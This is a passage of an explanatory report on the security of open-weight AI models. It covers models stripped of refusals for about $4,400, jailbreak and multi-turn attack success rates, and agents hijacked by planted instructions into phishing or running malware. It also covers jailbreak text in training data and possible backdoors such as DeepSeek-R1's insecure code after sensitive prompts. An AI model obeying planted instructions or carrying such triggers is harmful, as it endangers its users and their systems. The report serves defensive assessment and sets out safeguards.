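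Wood and Stringer cite research showing that malware hidden with steganography has evaded detection in smartphone app stores. On model hubs, malicious pickle files were going undetected without it. TNN Support's article says that Hugging Face had detected none of the roughly 100 models that JFrog flagged. If scanners get better at reading pickle files, attackers will have more reason to hide the payload.

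### Models without refusals

Jailbreaking by editing the weights is the most clearly in use of the four attacks. Harabor and colleagues counted more than 9,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, far more than any count of confirmed malicious models. Download figures don't show how many people use such models to cause harm, because many want them for fiction or legitimate security work, or just dislike refusals.

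Removing the refusals from a very large model is also affordable. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. One of its examples is the newest model from Zhipu, also known as Z.AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report says that an estimated $4,400 was enough to lower the model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%. Tse and colleagues expected safeguards on the largest models to last somewhat longer because of the computing cost, but even a small criminal group could afford $4,400.

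The House report also describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for penetration testing (probing a network by attacking it) that ran on a DeepSeek model. This is evidence that attackers use open-weight models, but they may not have to jailbreak them, since a model may treat penetration testing as legitimate work and help without any pretext.

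#### Outside tests of refusals

Several organisations have tested how well released models refuse harmful requests without changing their weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated three DeepSeek models in September 2025. The most secure, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. In simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

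The difference between 94% and 8% is too large to be an accident of sampling, but CAISI isn't neutral. It is officially instructed to evaluate Chinese models and to assess "adversary AI systems", and the announcement of the results quotes the US commerce secretary saying that "American AI dominates". CAISI also compared downloadable models with four American models, of which only gpt-oss has open weights. The other three were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4.

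CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable to a Chinese model. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on 30 malicious requests about hacking, both without a jailbreak and with the most effective of 30 public ones. The model refused most of the requests either way. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so counting every answer as a success would overstate how much they helped an attacker. None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on agents that used GLM-5.2. CAISI also developed more demanding attacks specifically for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as American closed models.

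Refusals depended heavily on how the request was worded. GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that required it to develop a working exploit as an agent but stated no openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI tested the closed models with their developers' filters switched on and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so it compared complete services with a bare model. The comparison fairly reflects what an attacker can get, but it doesn't show which model has the better refusal training.

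That month, the security company F5 gave GLM-5.2 a score of 46.58 on its index of resistance to jailbreaks and prompt injection, far below Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B at 81.13 and the leader, Claude Sonnet 5, at 93.08. This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 seemed more robust than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. The two testers used different attacks and requests and compared different sets of models, any of which could explain the disagreement. A company choosing a model shouldn't rely on either ranking alone.

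Most such tests send each request in a single message. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco tested eight open-weight models with attacks spread over several messages, in which the attacker can rephrase a request or build up to it gradually. Success rates ranged from about 26% for a small Google model to 93% for Mistral Large 2. These were between two and ten times the rates for single messages. Some of that increase comes from giving the attacker more chances, which real users also have. Cisco sells tools that protect companies from such attacks.

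On December 1, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index that also penalises models for refusing too much. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. One of its five tests uses common jailbreak techniques. The company tests closed models through their developers' services and runs open ones locally without added safety filters. It developed the accompanying list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both publish models, and with support from several security vendors.

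None of these tests changes the weights, and CAISI says its results are a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model. A high score is useful to a company that hosts the model for customers, but it gives little assurance against someone who downloads an abliterated copy. CAISI's published December 2025 findings on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking cover the model's abilities, censorship and popularity but include no jailbreak test.

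### Backdoors and poisoned data

No one has publicly confirmed a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to a Rest of World article summarised in Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented in a major Chinese AI* (August 2026). This account is second-hand, but the closest cases don't contradict it.

The closest case to a planted attack is Pliny the Liberator's jailbreak text in R1's training data. If Banerjee and Aarne's account is right, someone outside the developer has already poisoned a widely used model. The text was in public repositories and its effect was a jailbreak, so the case is weak evidence of what a more discreet attacker could do.

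Governments influence training data on a much larger scale. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies, including an audit across countries, and concludes that state control of the media already affects models' output through their training data. This works much like deliberate data poisoning, but the effect on models could be a by-product, because a government that controls its press mainly wants to influence its own citizens.

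Developers also train political behaviour into their models directly. In CAISI's tests, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English. The language could count as a trigger, though hardly a hidden one, because anyone can discover the difference by asking the same question in both languages.

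#### DeepSeek's insecure code

The most discussed possible backdoor is a behaviour of DeepSeek-R1 that the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025. According to a summary by CEIAS, a think tank that studies Asia, the model wrote insecure code about 19% of the time, and severe security flaws became up to 50% more likely when the request included politically sensitive details irrelevant to the programming task, for example that the program was for use in Tibet.

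If the 50% is a relative increase from that baseline, the rate rises from 19% to at most

0.19 × 1.5 ≈ 0.285, or 28.5%.

In 20 programs, that would be about six insecure ones instead of four, a difference an ordinary user would not notice. A tester would need around 150 programs with the sensitive detail and 150 without it to clearly distinguish a gap of this size from chance. "Up to" also means this was the largest increase among the contexts tested, and the largest of many noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate.

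The data don't show that the effect is deliberate, although the title of *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, suggests it could be. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to write insecure code. It suggested that the insecure code was a side effect of training the model to follow the party line, since teaching a model one narrow behaviour can change how it acts in unrelated situations. The model may have learned to associate certain words with things it should reject, and that association could affect the code it writes. CEIAS also treats the result as a side effect of political training.

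The pattern also looks unlike most backdoors that researchers have planted on purpose. Those usually produce a specific result most of the time when the trigger is present and rarely otherwise, while R1 often writes insecure code anyway and does so somewhat more often after certain words. The backdoor could still be deliberate, because a careful attacker might choose a small increase to make it look accidental. Investigators would need DeepSeek's training data or internal records to settle the question, and a developer that releases only the weights discloses neither.

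If sensitive words raise the rate of security flaws, a company that uses the code will have less safe programs whether or not anyone planned it, and reviewing the code would help either way. Intent matters more to governments deciding whether to treat a developer as hostile.

#### The House report

The House committees' inquiry looked more at where American companies get their models than at what is inside them. The official announcement, the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), lists the models' origin, data and training, possible unauthorised copying of American models, and how companies acquire the models. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the findings came from hearings, classified briefings, government advisories and briefings by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

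Bot Mutiny, whose writer read roughly the first 20 of the report's 50 pages, reports that Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 customer interactions a day. DoorDash has made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading model hub over the previous year.

The evidence on security is thinner. The report's fifth finding is that the models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the report bases this finding on research on insecure code after politically sensitive prompts, the hacking ability of Zhipu's model and how easily its refusals can be removed. The research on insecure code resembles CrowdStrike's result, which doesn't establish a backdoor. The other two concern what people can do with a model and would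 apply equally to an American open-weight model of the same ability.

One of the government advisories the House report draws on, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses six Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones. Its summary doesn't allege that the resulting models contain backdoors. The House report also has a classified annex, so the committees may have seen evidence that outsiders can't assess. The Republican chairmen of the two committees wrote the report, and they want the government to build an American alternative to Chinese models.

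#### What the lack of confirmed cases means

How reassuring it is that nobody has confirmed a backdoor depends on how likely people were to find one. Let p be the probability that a major open-weight model has a planted backdoor, before considering the lack of reports, and let d be the probability that someone would have found and published it by now. If nobody has, the probability becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

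If p is 10% and d is 90%, for example, the lack of reports reduces the probability to 1.1%. If d is 5% instead, it reduces the probability only to 9.5%.

For a crude backdoor in a popular model, d might be fairly high. Millions of people use these models, security companies would gain publicity from a discovery, and American officials who cite backdoors as a danger would welcome an example. Someone would probably have found a backdoor that responded to a common phrase. But a trigger that names one company's internal software would never appear in anyone else's prompts, and detection methods have missed many backdoors that researchers planted to test them. Data hidden in weights would also be hard to find, since malware scanners have almost always missed it in tests. Scanners can read the instructions in a pickle file, so finding no malicious pickle files would be much better evidence that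 none exist.

A security certificate can't solve the problem, for the same reason. War on the Rocks, a site about defence policy, argues that nobody can certify even a mid-sized model as free of backdoors. A company that found a backdoor in its own systems might keep quiet to protect its reputation, which would make d even smaller.

### What hubs and users can do

The usual protections come from ordinary software security, and most of them protect the computer better than they protect the model's behaviour:

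| Measure | Helps against | Doesn't help against |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning files for code | Malicious pickle files and recognisable loaders | Backdoors in the weights, hidden data, code the scanner can't interpret |
| Using safetensors with trusted loading code | Code that runs on loading | Backdoors in the weights, or a loader that arrives separately |
| Checking the publisher's signature | Impostors, and changes made after publication | A dishonest publisher, or an honest one whose training data was poisoned |
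| Pinning a version | Malicious changes to the repository later on | Anything already in that version |
| Isolating the model | Damage to the computer from malicious files, hidden malware or a backdoored agent | Bad advice, or insecure code that someone uses elsewhere |

None of these measures prevents jailbreaks, because people who download a model that doesn't refuse requests usually want it for that reason. A company that hosts a model can filter prompts and answers, but only on its own service.

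At the time of JFrog's investigation, Hugging Face marked suspicious pickle files as unsafe but still let people download them, so scanning protected only users who heeded the warning. The scanner also missed a test model that JFrog uploaded. Blocking every flagged file would be safer, but it would also block many harmless models in older formats. Converting those models to safetensors is better where possible, because the converted files no longer contain code that users must rely on a scanner to check.

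To sign a model, the publisher computes a hash of its files and signs the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files haven't changed since. This would expose a stranger who passes off an altered Llama as Meta's, if the user checks against Meta's real key. Signing helps much less with the thousands of models from anonymous individuals, where a valid signature shows only that the same unknown person made both the signature and the file.

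Pinning a version means telling the software to fetch one exact copy of a model instead of whatever the repository currently holds. If someone later breaks into the publisher's account and replaces the files, users who pinned the old copy don't receive the replacements. They also miss security fixes until they update by hand. The pin should cover any custom code as well as the weights, since an attacker could change the code alone.

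An isolated machine that blocked outgoing connections would have stopped the attack, because goober2's reverse shell had to contact an outside server. Malware that doesn't need an outside server would still run, so the isolated machine should also have no access to valuable files or passwords. Users can rarely isolate a working agent this completely, because it needs some files and often the internet to do its job.

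A company also has to know which models it is using. Anysphere built Cursor's flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, and the House report says this became public only after an independent developer recognised it. The report recommends a standard for recording models' origins and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and other AI components in a product. If someone found a backdoor in a popular model, companies could use these records to look up which of their products contained it, though the records would not detect the backdoor themselves. Replacing the model might still be slow. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, although it could move most of its other uses almost immediately.
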